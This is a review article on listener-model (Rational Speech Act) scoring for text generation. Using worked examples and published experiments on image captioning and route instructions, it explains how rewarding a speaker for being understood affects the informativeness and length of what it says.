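# Rewarding language models for being understood: listener-model scoring and the length of what they say

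## How a modelled listener scores what a speaker says

Listener-model scoring uses two models to generate text. A *speaker model* produces text to convey some content, such as which image in a row the reader should pick. A *listener model* reads the text and guesses the content, assigning a probability to each possibility. The *recovery score* is the probability the listener model assigns to the intended content, or a measure of how successfully it recovers that content. A system can use this score to choose between drafts, guide the choice of the next word, or train the speaker model.

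The method grew out of philosophy of language and cognitive science, where researchers built pairs of speaker and listener models to explain how people talk. Engineers adopted it because it rewards text for informing the reader, which fluent text can fail to do. Its effect on length is harder to predict. A longer description usually contains more clues, so a reward for being understood might encourage verbosity, but people often make themselves understood in two words. Whether a given system favours longer or shorter text depends on details of the scoring rule, most of which appear in an example with three pins.

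### Grice's maxim as a formula

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, and he spelled out this expectation as a list of maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. He compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects the helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

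Grice himself doubted the rule against giving too much information. Doing so, he thought, might be "merely a waste of time" rather than a breach of cooperation. He granted that surplus information can raise side issues or send hearers looking for a point that isn't there, but he suspected that a separate maxim of relevance would cover this. He put his instruction to be brief under manner, which covers how people say things, so it addresses surplus words rather than surplus information.

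The formula that came out of this work keeps only the second. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, started from the assumption that speakers are informative but no more so than the task needs, and built what the field now calls the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its usual form. At the bottom is a *base listener*, written L0, which takes words literally. It rules out every item of which the utterance is false and, if it had no expectations beforehand, spreads its probability evenly over the rest. Above it stands a *pragmatic speaker*, which chooses its words by simulating how that listener will read them. For a target t and an utterance u, the speaker computes

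utility(u, t) = log L0(t | u) − C(u)

The first term is the recovery score on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the listener gives the target a probability of 1, and becomes more negative as that probability falls. C(u) is the cost of the utterance, called a *length cost* when it grows with the number of words or tokens. The speaker then picks u with probability proportional to exp(α × utility), where α sets how strongly the speaker favours utterances with higher utility. At α = 0 the speaker chooses at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the utterance with the highest utility.

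Scontras and colleagues split this rule into three factors and match each to a maxim: truth to quality, informativeness to quantity, economy to manner. Their informativeness factor leaves out the quantity maxim's limit of "no more than is required". Extra information raises the score or leaves it unchanged, so any brevity comes from the cost term. Frank and Goodman could ignore this in the founding paper because their speakers had only single words to choose from. They treated all the words as equally costly, as Degen, Hawkins and colleagues (2019) point out in *When redundancy is useful*.

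### Three pins

In a *reference game*, the speaker describes one item of a set and the listener must pick it out. In one example, the target is a small red pin, and the *distractors* (the other items) are a large red pin and a large blue pin.

Suppose first that the listener model is exact, meaning each word is either true or false of each pin. "Pin" fits all three, so the listener gives the target a probability of 1/3. "Red pin" rules out the blue one and gives 1/2. "Small pin" and "small red pin" each leave only the target, so both give 1.

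The pattern holds for any set of items. With an exact listener and no prior expectations, the recovery score is one divided by the number of items that fit the description. Adding a word that is true of the target can rule out other items but never the target, so the score either rises or stays the same. Once only the target fits, the score is 1 and further true words cannot raise it. "Small red metal pin with a round head", if true, also scores 1.

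An exact listener therefore gives the speaker no reason to add or omit surplus words. Without a penalty for length, the pragmatic speaker is as likely to produce "small red pin" as "small pin". Any positive penalty per word makes the shorter phrase more likely. If the penalty is 1 per word and α is 1, the speaker choosing between these two phrases produces the shorter with probability 0.73 and the longer with probability 0.27.

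The form of the length penalty matters more as texts get longer. A flat penalty per word counts the hundredth word as much as the third. *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (2024) instead uses the logarithm of the length, which amounts to dividing the listener's probability by the length of the utterance. If length is counted in words and the listener is certain to pick the right pin from either phrase, "small pin" scores 1/2 and "small red pin" 1/3. The third word adds about 0.41 to the penalty on the log scale, but a twenty-first word would add only 0.05, so the penalty strongly discourages extra words in short phrases but has little effect in paragraphs. *From partners to populations* (2021), a model of how people settle on shared names for things, splits a single weight between informativeness and saving words, so giving more to one leaves less for the other.

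### A listener that can be wrong

A noisy listener gives a size word a value of 0.8 for a pin of the right size and 0.2 for a pin of the wrong size. Colour words are more reliable, with values of 0.99 for the right colour and 0.01 for the wrong one. When a phrase has two adjectives, the listener multiplies their values for each pin, then divides each pin's result by the sum over all three pins.

For "small pin" the totals are 0.8 for the target and 0.2 for each of the others, so the target gets 0.8/1.2, or 0.667. For "small red pin" the totals are 0.792, 0.198 and 0.002, so the target gets 0.798.

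| Phrase | Exact listener | Noisy listener | Log of the noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pin | 0.333 | 0.333 | −1.10 |
| red pin | 0.5 | 0.497 | −0.70 |
| small pin | 1 | 0.667 | −0.41 |
| small red pin | 1 | 0.798 | −0.23 |

"Red" added nothing to the score with the exact listener. With the noisy listener, it raises the log score by about 0.18, because that listener still gives the large blue pin some probability and the colour word removes nearly all of it. The speaker therefore keeps "red" only if the penalty per word is below 0.18.

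A redundant size word raises the score much less than a redundant colour word does. If the target is the large blue pin, "blue pin" already scores 0.980, and "large blue pin" scores 0.988, a gain of less than 0.01. With a penalty of, say, 0.05 per word, a speaker will add redundant colour words but leave out redundant size words.

The score still cannot fall when the speaker adds a true word, provided that the word fits the target at least as well as it fits everything else. But the score no longer stops rising, because every competitor keeps some probability that another word can reduce. The gains do shrink. Once the listener's probability for the target reaches 0.798, the log score can rise by only another 0.23, so with a penalty of 0.1 per word, at most two more words could raise the score by enough to offset their penalties.

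Multiplying the values also means that repeating a word can raise the score. The phrase "small small pin" scores 0.64/0.72, or 0.889, which is higher than the score for "small red pin". The calculation treats the second "small" as new evidence, although a person would learn nothing from it. This does no harm in a hand-built model, because the researcher lists the allowed phrases. It is a larger worry when a speaker can say anything to a listener model with a similar flaw.

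### Why people say "the small blue pin"

Degen and colleagues proposed the noisy listener to explain a habit that had long been a problem for theories of rational speech. When people are asked to single out an object that differs from its neighbours in size, they very often mention its colour too. In an earlier study by van Gompel and co-authors, they did so 79 per cent of the time, but they added a needless size word only 7 per cent of the time. Many psychologists concluded that speakers are not economical. Degen and colleagues argue that the extra colour word helps the listener identify the object, because colour words are more reliable than size words.

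Their first experiment paired people online, with one typing descriptions and the other clicking on the object described. The 58 pairs produced 2,076 descriptions, after exclusions, from scenes in which either size or colour alone would have been enough. Speakers added redundant colours far more often than redundant sizes. They did so more often when more of the distractors differed from the target in colour, which is when a colour word removes the most doubt. The model's predictions correlated with the observed proportions at 0.99. The best-fitting values were 0.79 for size words and 0.88 for colour words, and the fitted penalty for each word was close to zero.

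The near-zero cost is weak evidence that people don't mind using extra words, because the model's listener may already penalize length. Degen and colleagues use almost the same three pins as an example, but print 0.48 and 0.50 where the calculation above gives 0.667 and 0.798. Their numbers follow if one exponentiates the fit values before dividing, a step missing from their written equation. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 makes them smaller, and exponentiating small values gives results that are close together, so each extra word makes the listener's guess slightly less certain. In their table, a redundant size word lowers the score from 0.57 to 0.52, whereas under the written equation it would raise the score slightly. Exponentiation therefore acts like a length cost built into the listener. The fitted model seems to include this step too: with the written equation and no cost, the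 fitted values would make needless size words at least as likely as not, and people rarely used them.

The second experiment, with 61 pairs, used food in odd colours. People tended to call a yellow banana "banana" and a blue one "blue banana", even with no other banana in sight, and the model once more did best without a cost term. In the third experiment, speakers chose between nouns such as "dalmatian", "dog" and "animal". There the data strongly favoured a cost term, and the cost that mattered was word length in letters. Speakers were more likely to replace "dog" with "pug" than with "chihuahua".

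It is still unclear what the noise consists of. It might be the difficulty of checking a property by eye, or that "small" depends on what the object is compared with. Subjectivity alone doesn't explain it, because people rate words like "wooden" as even more objective than colour words. In an earlier study that Degen and colleagues cite, people nevertheless used words like "wooden" redundantly only about as often as size words.

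The noisy listener is a good model of what speakers say, but it overestimates how often people misunderstand them. Human listeners picked the wrong object less than 1 per cent of the time in all three experiments, whereas the noisy listener would miss one time in three on "small pin". With so few errors, redundancy could hardly improve accuracy. It might save time instead, but Degen and colleagues find the earlier studies divided, with listeners responding faster to redundant descriptions in some and slower in others. The slower responses came in scenes where the extra word added little information.

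### Three uses of one score

Most systems that generate text replace the hand-written listener with a neural network trained on examples. Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *Colors in Context*, for example, trained a network to read a colour description and give probabilities to three patches of colour. A trained listener is almost never exact, so the arithmetic of the noisy pins applies to it, without the guarantee that a true word cannot hurt. Such systems usually have a *base speaker* as well, written S0, a model trained to imitate human descriptions before any reasoning about a listener. A common way to combine the two is

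score(u) = w × log L0(t | u) + (1 − w) × log S0(u | t)

where w is the *listener weight*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the recovery score counts against the base speaker's own probability.

The simplest use of the score is *reranking*, which means sampling several candidates from the base speaker and keeping the one that scores best. This requires no further training. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) does something similar with 32 candidate clues from a language model. It multiplies the two probabilities, which corresponds to a listener weight of one half, and samples from the result.

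The listener can also score a text while the speaker is still writing it. In *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (2023), the base speaker proposes several next tokens, and CLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, compares each unfinished caption with the target image and its distractors. The captions with the best combined score go on to the next step.

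Scoring word by word changes the effect of a length penalty. With the exact listener from before and a penalty of 1 per word, a speaker who has said "small" can continue with "pin" or "red". Either word leaves the listener certain and adds a penalty of 1, so the two are equally likely. After "red" the phrase still needs its noun, so the speaker adds "pin" with probability 1 whatever the penalty. The third word's penalty therefore doesn't affect any choice, and "small red pin" has a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.27 when whole phrases are scored.

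Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics*, worked out the same figures for a red dress next to a blue hat and used them to predict that Spanish speakers would add fewer redundant colours than English speakers. In Spanish the noun comes first, so the speaker can stop after it, and the length penalty again favours the short phrase, which gets 0.73 whether phrases are scored whole or word by word. Spanish speakers do in fact add fewer redundant colours. A noisy listener that scores whole phrases does not explain this difference, since "el vestido rojo" carries the same information as "the red dress". The paper then tested both speakers on a collection of human descriptions, limited to phrases of one or two words. Over 114 scenes with pictures of people, the whole-phrase speaker rated 120 two-word phrases as optimal and the word-by-word speaker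 287, with the same length penalty. For 83 furniture scenes the counts were 88 and 149.

The third use is as a *listener reward*, the recovery score serving as the training signal for a speaker. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, compared this with the alternatives on two reference games, one with coloured shapes and one with the colour patches of Monroe and colleagues. One speaker searched every possible utterance, another reranked five candidates, and a third learned from the listener's log score minus a length cost. On the colour patches the trained speaker did best, with 94 per cent accuracy against 67 for a plain captioning model. It also used more words when the colours were close together, as people do. The reranker did not adjust its length to any clear extent, even though it paid 1 per token where the trained speaker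 paid 0.01. (The full search, which was feasible only for the shapes, made do with 0.0001, little more than a tie-breaker.)

Those accuracies come from other listener models, which White and colleagues trained on separate data so that a speaker could not score well by exploiting the quirks of its own listener. No person read the descriptions. The trained speaker's descriptions scored higher than human-written ones, which they attribute to the listener being an imperfect substitute for a person. The trained speaker's wording had also drifted further from ordinary English than the reranker's.

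Reward training of this kind resembles tuning chatbots on people's preferences. *CRAFT* (2026) cites a proof by Nguyen that such tuning amounts to building a pragmatic speaker whose "listener" is a learned reward function. However, that function predicts approval and does not recover what the speaker meant.

### Brevity without a length cost

A system can produce short text without an explicit penalty per word, partly because of the base speaker's probability. Each token multiplies the probability of a text by a number no greater than 1, so the probability cannot rise as the text grows. *(RSA)^2* (2025), a paper on figurative language, proves that a cost term and a prior probability over utterances are interchangeable in the RSA formula. *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* (2020) defines the cost of a word as the negative logarithm of the base speaker's probability for it.

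If a base speaker gives "small pin" twice the probability of "small red pin", the longer phrase's log probability is 0.69 lower, while its log score from the noisy listener is only 0.18 higher. The longer phrase therefore wins only if the listener weight exceeds about 0.79. But the base speaker doesn't always favour the shorter phrase. If it learned from people who habitually say "small red pin", it may give that phrase the higher probability, and imitating human habits then adds words. A speaker that learns from the listener reward alone, like the one White and colleagues trained, has only its explicit cost term to limit length.

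The pool of candidates also limits length, since reranking can only select texts that were sampled. In the colour games of Monroe and colleagues, people used an average of 1.7 words when the three patches were far apart in colour and 3.3 when all three were close. The researchers' base speaker averaged 2.0 and 3.7, and so did the pragmatic speaker they derived from the trained listener, as one would expect if its candidates came from the base speaker.

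A candidate pool can exclude good text as well as long text. Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts (2018), in *Pragmatically Informative Image Captioning with Character-Level Inference*, generated pragmatic captions one character at a time with a listener weight of about 0.83. A separately trained model then used each caption to try to pick the right image out of ten. On one test set, it succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time with the base speaker's captions and 68 per cent with the pragmatic ones. When only the pragmatic caption succeeded, it was missing from the base speaker's 50 best captions 66 per cent of the time, so a reranker limited to those 50 could not have chosen it.

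Finally, the channel may limit how much the speaker can say. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), a study of spoken alerts in a time-critical task, limits the total amount its planner can say across a series of alerts, so words used in one alert are unavailable for later ones. Models of this type predict the largest benefit for listeners who already know most, because they can fill in what an alert omits. In the pin example, if the listener starts out 90 per cent sure that the speaker wants the small red one, the word "pin" alone scores 0.9, and adding all the adjectives can raise the log score by only about 0.1.

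## Picking captions that single out one image

Captioning models learn from descriptions that people wrote for one picture at a time, so a caption can be accurate without helping anyone tell the picture from a similar one. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) give the example of a cartoon owl that wears a hat and sits in a tree. Captions about the hat or the tree would both be true of the target scene, but only the one about the tree distinguishes it from the other scene, which has no tree. Their captioning system appears to have been the first to reason explicitly about a listener, and they trained it on ordinary captions alone.

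### Reranking captions of cartoon scenes

The data were 10,020 cartoon scenes, each with up to six captions. The models receive each scene as a list of features, such as which objects it contains and where they are, rather than as pixels.

The base listener turns a description and two scenes into vectors, and a small neural network scores how well each scene matches the description. For training, Andreas and Klein took a scene, one of its captions and a second scene drawn at random, then adjusted the network to raise the probability of the scene the caption belonged to. Drawing the second scene at random meant they didn't have to collect pairs of similar scenes, but most training pairs were easy to tell apart.

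The base speaker takes only one scene as input and predicts the caption word by word from the scene and the words so far. Training raises the probability it assigns to the captions people wrote.

To describe a target, the system samples captions from the base speaker, which has no access to the distractor, and reranks them using the weighted score described earlier. Andreas and Klein chose a listener weight of 0.98.

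The base speaker gets a weight of 0.02 to keep the captions in recognisable English, because a learned listener may respond correctly to strings that no person would write. Andreas and Klein also rely on the base speaker for brevity. In their reading of Grice, it stops the system from saying too much, while the listener stops it from saying too little. But at a weight of 0.02, the base speaker does little to limit length. If an extra word makes a caption ten times less probable for the base speaker, the longer caption still scores higher when the word raises the listener's probability from 0.90 to 0.95. The pool of candidates probably limits length more. The paper doesn't report caption length for any of its systems, but the four outputs it prints as a random selection have six or seven words each.

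Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then acted as listeners. They saw two scenes and a caption and chose the scene it described, so guessing would be right half the time. The general test set had 200 pairs of scenes that differed in up to four objects, and the hard set had 200 pairs that differed in exactly one. With the reranked captions, workers chose correctly 81 per cent of the time on the general set and 68 per cent on the hard set. With the base speaker's captions, they were correct 64 and 53 per cent of the time. With captions from an earlier method, which trains a captioner to contrast images, they were correct 69 and 58 per cent of the time.

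The gain depends on sampling enough candidate captions. On development data, accuracy was 66 per cent with one sample, which is the same as using the base speaker alone. It rose to 75 per cent with ten samples, 83 with 100 and 85 with 1,000.

People also rated the fluency of single sentences from 1 to 5. With all the weight on the listener, accuracy was highest but fluency fell. With a listener weight of 0.98, the captions scored 4.8, the same as the base speaker's, with little loss of accuracy. The trade-off may be sharper than these results suggest, because when Andreas and Klein varied the weight, each pair had only ten candidates, all from the base speaker, so there were few odd strings that the listener could score highly. Their main test used 100 candidates, and they report no fluency ratings for it.

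For the one image pair where the paper prints several captions, lowering the listener weight made the captions more generic but not shorter. With all the weight on the listener, the caption was "a hamburger on the ground". At a listener weight of 0.9 it was "mike is holding the burger", and at 0.8 it was "the airplane is in the sky".

### A listener trained separately from the captioner

*Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* took on a harder task, with ten very similar photographs instead of two cartoons. Several earlier systems had no separate listener. Some derived one from the captioner by Bayes' rule, favouring the image that would make the captioner most likely to produce the caption. Such a listener can strongly favour one image even when the caption is nonsense. Suppose the captioner gives a garbled string a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for the target and 10⁻²³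 for a single distractor. Both numbers are negligible, but the first is a thousand times larger, so the derived listener gives the target a probability of 99.9 per cent. The 2023 method, PICL, uses CLIP as its listener because CLIP's ratings of captions had agreed well with people's in earlier work.

The researchers chose the listener weight using a third model, ALBEF, which they had trained further on human-written captions for these image sets. They generated captions at many weights and kept the weight at which ALBEF most often picked the right image. The paper doesn't report the chosen weight.

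The researchers tuned two older methods in the same way. One is the derived listener just described. The other, "emitter-suppressor", favours words that have a high probability under the captioner for the target image and a low probability for the distractors. Because this tuning produced very garbled captions from both methods, they also ran them at gentler settings, where the captions' perplexity matched that of PICL's. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Three workers judged each caption for 100 image sets. ALBEF's figures below are for the full test set.

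| Source of captions | ALBEF picks target (%) | People pick target (%) | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 74.2 | 81.7 | 4.76 |
| Base speaker | 54.2 | 48.7 | 4.80 |
| PICL | 77.3 | 65.7 | 4.07 |
| Emitter-suppressor, tuned by ALBEF | 77.5 | 54.0 | 3.59 |
| Emitter-suppressor, gentler | 73.2 | 63.7 | 4.54 |
| Derived listener, tuned by ALBEF | 64.3 | 50.7 | 2.87 |
| Derived listener, gentler | 62.9 | 53.3 | 4.23 |

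PICL's captions helped people much more than the base speaker's did, but they were somewhat less fluent. The emitter-suppressor rows show that giving informativeness too much weight makes captions harder for people to use. Moving to the gentler setting lowered ALBEF's accuracy by about four points and raised people's by almost ten. ALBEF could use captions that were too garbled for human readers, even though the researchers had picked it as an independent check on the captions.

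At the gentler setting, emitter-suppressor trailed PICL by only two points, or six judgements out of 300, and its captions were more fluent. The clearest advantage of the CLIP listener is therefore that automatic tuning arrives at a usable weight. Scoring unfinished captions also seems to help, since ALBEF's accuracy fell from 77.3 to 65.4 per cent when CLIP only reranked finished ones.

The paper reports no caption lengths, but in its opening example, a photograph of library shelves, the base speaker's caption has eight words, PICL's has ten and the human one has 29. For the harder half of the same image collection, in which each set consists of neighbouring video frames, *Communication breakdown* (Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 23.2 tokens per human caption and 11.4 per caption from an ordinary captioner that saw only the target.

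A retrieval model identified images better from the short machine captions, while people did better with the long human ones. The CLIP-based retriever found the right frame 27.9 per cent of the time from the machine captions and 17.4 per cent from the human ones. Dessì and colleagues then gave people a subset balanced so that the retriever was right half the time with machine captions. People got 12.8 per cent right with those captions, where guessing would give 10, and 54.3 per cent with the human-written ones. The human writers could see the distractors, so length alone can't explain these results. The captioner and the retriever also both used CLIP to encode images, so they may have shared cues that people lack. No listener score had shaped these captions, so a speaker and a listener model can share such cues before anyone optimises for them.

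### Training a speaker to skip the search

Reranking 100 captions for every picture is slow, so Andreas and Klein trained a new speaker, which could see both scenes, to imitate the captions their reranker had chosen. People picked the right scene 83 per cent of the time with the reranker's captions, 69 per cent with the new speaker's and 66 per cent with the base speaker's. The difference between the two speakers was not significant. Andreas and Klein suggest that the new network was too shallow, or that randomly paired scenes were too easy for it to learn much from them.

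White and colleagues trained their speaker on the listener's score. The speaker sees the target and both distractors and produces a description. Training then works backwards through the listener to estimate how each word affected the score. This detailed signal seems to be important, because another speaker, rewarded only when the listener picked the right image, did no better than a plain captioner on coloured shapes and learned nothing on colour patches.

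The trained speaker beat the reranker on colour patches but only matched it on shapes. The paper shows the reranker's accuracy and all the average lengths only in charts, without giving the numbers.

With the trained speaker's length penalty of 0.01 per token, adding a token is worthwhile if it multiplies the listener's probability for the target image by at least 1.01 or so. With the reranker's penalty of 1, the token must multiply that probability by 2.7, which is impossible if it is already above 37 per cent. The large penalty may be one reason the reranker barely adjusted the length of its captions. Another may be that it had few candidates to choose from, all generated by a speaker that wasn't given the distractor images.

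A speaker can learn some of this adjustment by imitation. On the colour patches, a captioner trained only to copy human descriptions, but shown all three patches, also used significantly more words when the colours were close. It adapted less well on shapes. On that task, the trained speaker shortened the "blue shape" of the training descriptions to "blue", a shorter form than any in the data.

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) found that the success on shapes depended on a vocabulary of 15 words. They trained some speakers with that vocabulary and others with one of about 51,000 tokens, this time with no penalty for length but a limit of ten tokens per description. With the large vocabulary, the listener used in training picked the right image in 94 per cent of new games, but a separately trained listener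 did so in only 36 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent. With the 15-word vocabulary, the training listener was right in 90 per cent of games and the separate listener in 80 per cent.

Only 1 per cent of the large-vocabulary speaker's tokens belonged to the language of shapes and colours. The listener had not been trained on such strings but still interpreted them with high confidence, so the speaker learned to produce whatever triggered the right answer. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the probabilities from 30 listeners trained on different data. These probabilities tend to differ for unfamiliar strings, so nonsense gets a lower reward. The share of relevant tokens rose to 48 per cent, and the speaker did much better with new listeners.

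The improved speaker still tended to repeat relevant words, and without a length penalty, nothing in its objective discouraged this. The paper doesn't report description lengths. A large vocabulary doesn't always lead to failure, since the colour-patch speaker of White and colleagues had around 1,400 words available and still succeeded with a separately trained listener. In both papers, though, every listener was a neural network.

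### Using CLIP as the reward

In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a captioner without penalising length. The reward was the log of the probability that CLIP gave to the target among 100 photographs. People then tried to find the target among ten similar images. They succeeded 47.6 per cent of the time with the fine-tuned captioner's text, 36.2 per cent with the original captioner's and 42.8 per cent with human captions.

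Those human captions were a weak standard because they came from text attached to images on web pages. One reads "digital art selected for the #". Human captions won easily in the PICL test, where people had written them to tell the images apart. Still, the gain over the original captioner is evidence that a listener reward can help human readers. Training moved the captions towards plain visual description, with many more colour words. The paper reports that captions were limited to 40 tokens and that most were much shorter, but it gives no average length.

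Leaving out the distractors can have a very different result. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) reports that rewarding only the similarity between caption and image, as CLIP measures it, leads to significantly longer captions with broken grammar and repeated words, like the "small small pin" of the worked example. In one set-up, the average number of repeated words per caption rose from 1.5 before this training to 11.8 after it. Moratelli and colleagues attribute this to CLIP treating a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. When they retrained CLIP with such faulty captions as negative examples, the average dropped to 2.7.

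However, distractors may not explain the difference. In the 2023 study, a plain similarity reward gave 85.2 per cent retrieval accuracy, close to the 86.2 per cent with distractors. The researchers noticed no repetition in their captions, which they credited to the fluent model they started from. Moratelli and colleagues also started from a trained captioner, though a small one.

Ordinary padding does not help CLIP find an image. Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026), in *When More Words Say Less*, had a language model write two longer versions of human captions for 5,000 photographs. The first said the same thing in more words, and the second added details from other captions of the same photograph. For each caption, they used CLIP to rank all 5,000 photographs from best to worst match. The correct photograph's average rank was 26.8 with the original caption, 34.2 with the padded one and 12.2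 with the detailed one. Thirty participants also preferred detailed captions to padded ones of the same length, but they were not asked to identify an image.

How Kapur and colleagues asked for brevity also mattered. When they told GPT-4o-mini to be as concise as possible, its descriptions became shorter and the target's rank improved slightly. When they set a limit of 200 characters instead, the target ranked about ten places lower than it did with the concise descriptions. None of these texts came from a speaker trained to raise CLIP's score, so the results don't rule out that such training could lead to the kind of repetition Moratelli and colleagues found.

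A speaker can also be too specific without being wordy. *Pragmatic Issue-Sensitive Image Captioning* covers captions that must identify a group of images rather than a single one. If the group is the red squares, "a red square" and "a small red square" get the same recovery score. The paper adds a second term that rewards a caption for spreading the listener's probability evenly across the group, so a detail that points to one member lowers the score. The term also discourages captions that mention properties true of other images in the group but not of the target, an error the researchers had noticed. In effect, it restores the half of Grice's quantity maxim that the standard formula omits, by penalising surplus information directly instead of counting words.

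## Route and task instructions tested on human followers

Reranked captions helped people choose between a few pictures. Following instructions is harder because the reader has to carry out a series of actions, often without seeing the whole scene, and can end up in many wrong places. An early mistake can also make every later sentence misleading. In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) extended reranking from captions to these tasks and had people follow the resulting instructions.

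### Choosing directions one sentence at a time

The tasks came from four simulated worlds. In SAIL, the follower walks through a grid of hallways with patterned walls and floors and a few objects. The other three, Alchemy, Scene and Tangrams, come from a collection called SCONE. In Alchemy, the follower pours, mixes and drains coloured beakers. In Scene, figures in a row come, go, swap places and take each other's hats. In Tangrams, the follower removes, swaps and reinserts shapes. Fried and colleagues used directions that people had already written for all four worlds to train a base speaker, which turns actions into sentences, and a base listener, which does the reverse.

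To describe a series of actions, the system splits it into segments and describes each in one sentence. In the SCONE worlds every segment is a single action, while in SAIL a separate model determines the segments. The base speaker proposes 20 sentences for the first segment by beam search, which builds sentences word by word and keeps only the 20 most probable beginnings at each step. For each candidate, the system computes a recovery score, which is the probability that the base listener would respond with exactly the intended actions. It combines this with the base speaker's probability in the same weighted score as for captions. The system keeps the highest-scoring sentence and moves on to the next segment, where the listener's response may also depend on the sentences already chosen.

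The number of sentences is therefore fixed before the listener reads anything, so the recovery score can affect only the length of each sentence. Because each choice is final, the system can't rely on a later sentence to clear up an ambiguity, which may favour self-contained sentences. There is no length penalty, so only the base speaker's probability and the pool of candidates limit the word count.

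For the human test, Fried and colleagues took 50 action sequences from each world and asked three Mechanical Turk workers to follow each set of directions. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the intended state.

| Source of directions | SAIL | Alchemy | Scene | Tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base speaker | 62.8 | 29.3 | 31.3 | 60.0 |
| Pragmatic speaker | 75.2 | 75.3 | 69.3 | 88.0 |
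| People | 73.2 | 83.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 |

On Alchemy and Scene, the listener score more than doubled the success rate. On SAIL, the two-point lead over human-written directions is only three attempts out of 150, so the two are about equal. The 22-point lead on Tangrams is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the human directions there were a weak standard. In one example, the human writer tells the follower to put a shape back without saying where. The base speaker's instruction also omits the position, but the pragmatic speaker's includes it.

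The pragmatic speaker had an unfair advantage because it combined ten speaker networks with ten listener networks, while the base speaker used ten in all. Fried and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with ten networks for each speaker. The gains were similar. Success rose, for example, from 30.7 to 74.7 per cent on Alchemy and from 58.7 to 92.7 per cent on Tangrams.

### Extra words in a hallway

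In an example from SAIL, the base speaker directs someone along a hallway with "walk forward four times". This is accurate, but a follower who is unsure which way they are facing at the start could walk four steps in the wrong direction. The pragmatic speaker adds that the destination is the intersection with the bare concrete hall, so its instruction still works for that follower.

Extra words helped with the noisy pins in the first section in the same way. Suppose the listener gives equal probability to two starting directions, and naming the landmark shows which is right. The extra words then raise the recovery score from 0.5 to 1, or by 0.69 on the log scale. If they also make the sentence 100 times less probable under the base speaker, its log probability falls by 4.6, and the longer sentence scores higher overall only when the listener weight is above 0.87.

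In the Tangrams example, the pragmatic speaker also adds information by giving the position of the shape. Fried and colleagues report no average lengths, so it is unclear how much longer its directions were overall. But they present resolving ambiguities as its main strength, and that usually requires more words.

### Why BLEU missed the gain

Researchers often judge generated text by BLEU, which measures how many of its words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in human-written reference texts. On Alchemy, BLEU fell from 19.3 to 18.7 while human success rose by 46 points. BLEU also fell on SAIL, from 12.0 to 10.8. It rose on the other two worlds, by 9.1 points on Scene and 1.3 on Tangrams, but the size of the change in BLEU did not predict how much people benefited.

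For example, if the reference is "turn left at the sofa", then "turn right at the sofa" and "at the sofa go left" each share with it four of their five words, two of their four pairs of consecutive words, one of their three triples and neither of their runs of four. BLEU therefore gives them the same score, although the first sends the follower the wrong way.

Useful additions can even lower the BLEU score. In the Tangrams example, the human writer left out the shape's position, so a speaker that includes it adds words that don't match the reference. Fried and colleagues still chose the listener weight for each world by maximising BLEU on development data. Choosing it by how well people followed the directions might have produced larger gains.

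### Generators that got people lost

Room-to-Room (R2R) is a collection of written directions for routes through 3D scans of real buildings. Researchers had mostly used speaker models trained on R2R to produce extra training data for follower models. *Speaker-Follower Models* (2018), which introduced one widely used speaker model, also applied pragmatic reasoning, but to the follower, using the speaker to help choose among possible routes.

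In *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021) had people follow directions from this generator and from a later one, EnvDrop. Neither generator appears to have used a listener score to select its wording, so the results are for base speakers. The 37 participants made nearly 12,000 attempts, moving through the scanned buildings on a screen and starting with only the written directions and a first-person view.

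On 340 routes in buildings from the training data, people reached the goal 42.3 per cent of the time with Speaker-Follower's directions, 47.7 per cent with EnvDrop's and 75.1 per cent with newly written human directions. They reached it 43.6 per cent of the time with directions from Crafty, a simple program that fills sentence templates with the names of nearby objects. Crafty had the advantage of object labels supplied by people, while the neural generators worked from images. In buildings outside the training data, the success rate was 35.8 per cent with Speaker-Follower and 42.3 per cent with EnvDrop.

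Human directions worked better than the generated ones even after they were altered to contain errors. Swapping words such as "left" and "right" lowered success to 58.9 per cent, and swapping the objects lowered it to 51.3 per cent. Success was 62.6 per cent when phrases were removed, repeated or reordered.

Longer directions did not reliably help people reach the goal. Crafty's directions were the longest, averaging 71 words, compared with 54 for those written by humans and 22 to 25 for those from the neural generators. People spent about 70 seconds on a route with Crafty's directions and 42 seconds with those from either neural generator, but reached the goal about equally often.

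### Predicting human success with a model

Zhao, Anderson and colleagues trained a compatibility model, a cheaper substitute for human tests that scores how well a set of directions matches a route. Part of the training resembles a reference game, in which the model must pick out the right route for each set of directions from the others in the same batch. The model also learns to reject directions and routes that the researchers deliberately damaged.

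They then checked whether the model could tell good directions from poor ones. Generated directions counted as good if at least two of three people had reached the goal by following them, and the original human directions in R2R all counted as good. When given a random pair of one good and one poor example, the model scored the good one higher 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model may have succeeded partly by recognising human style, since every human-written text was in the "good" group.

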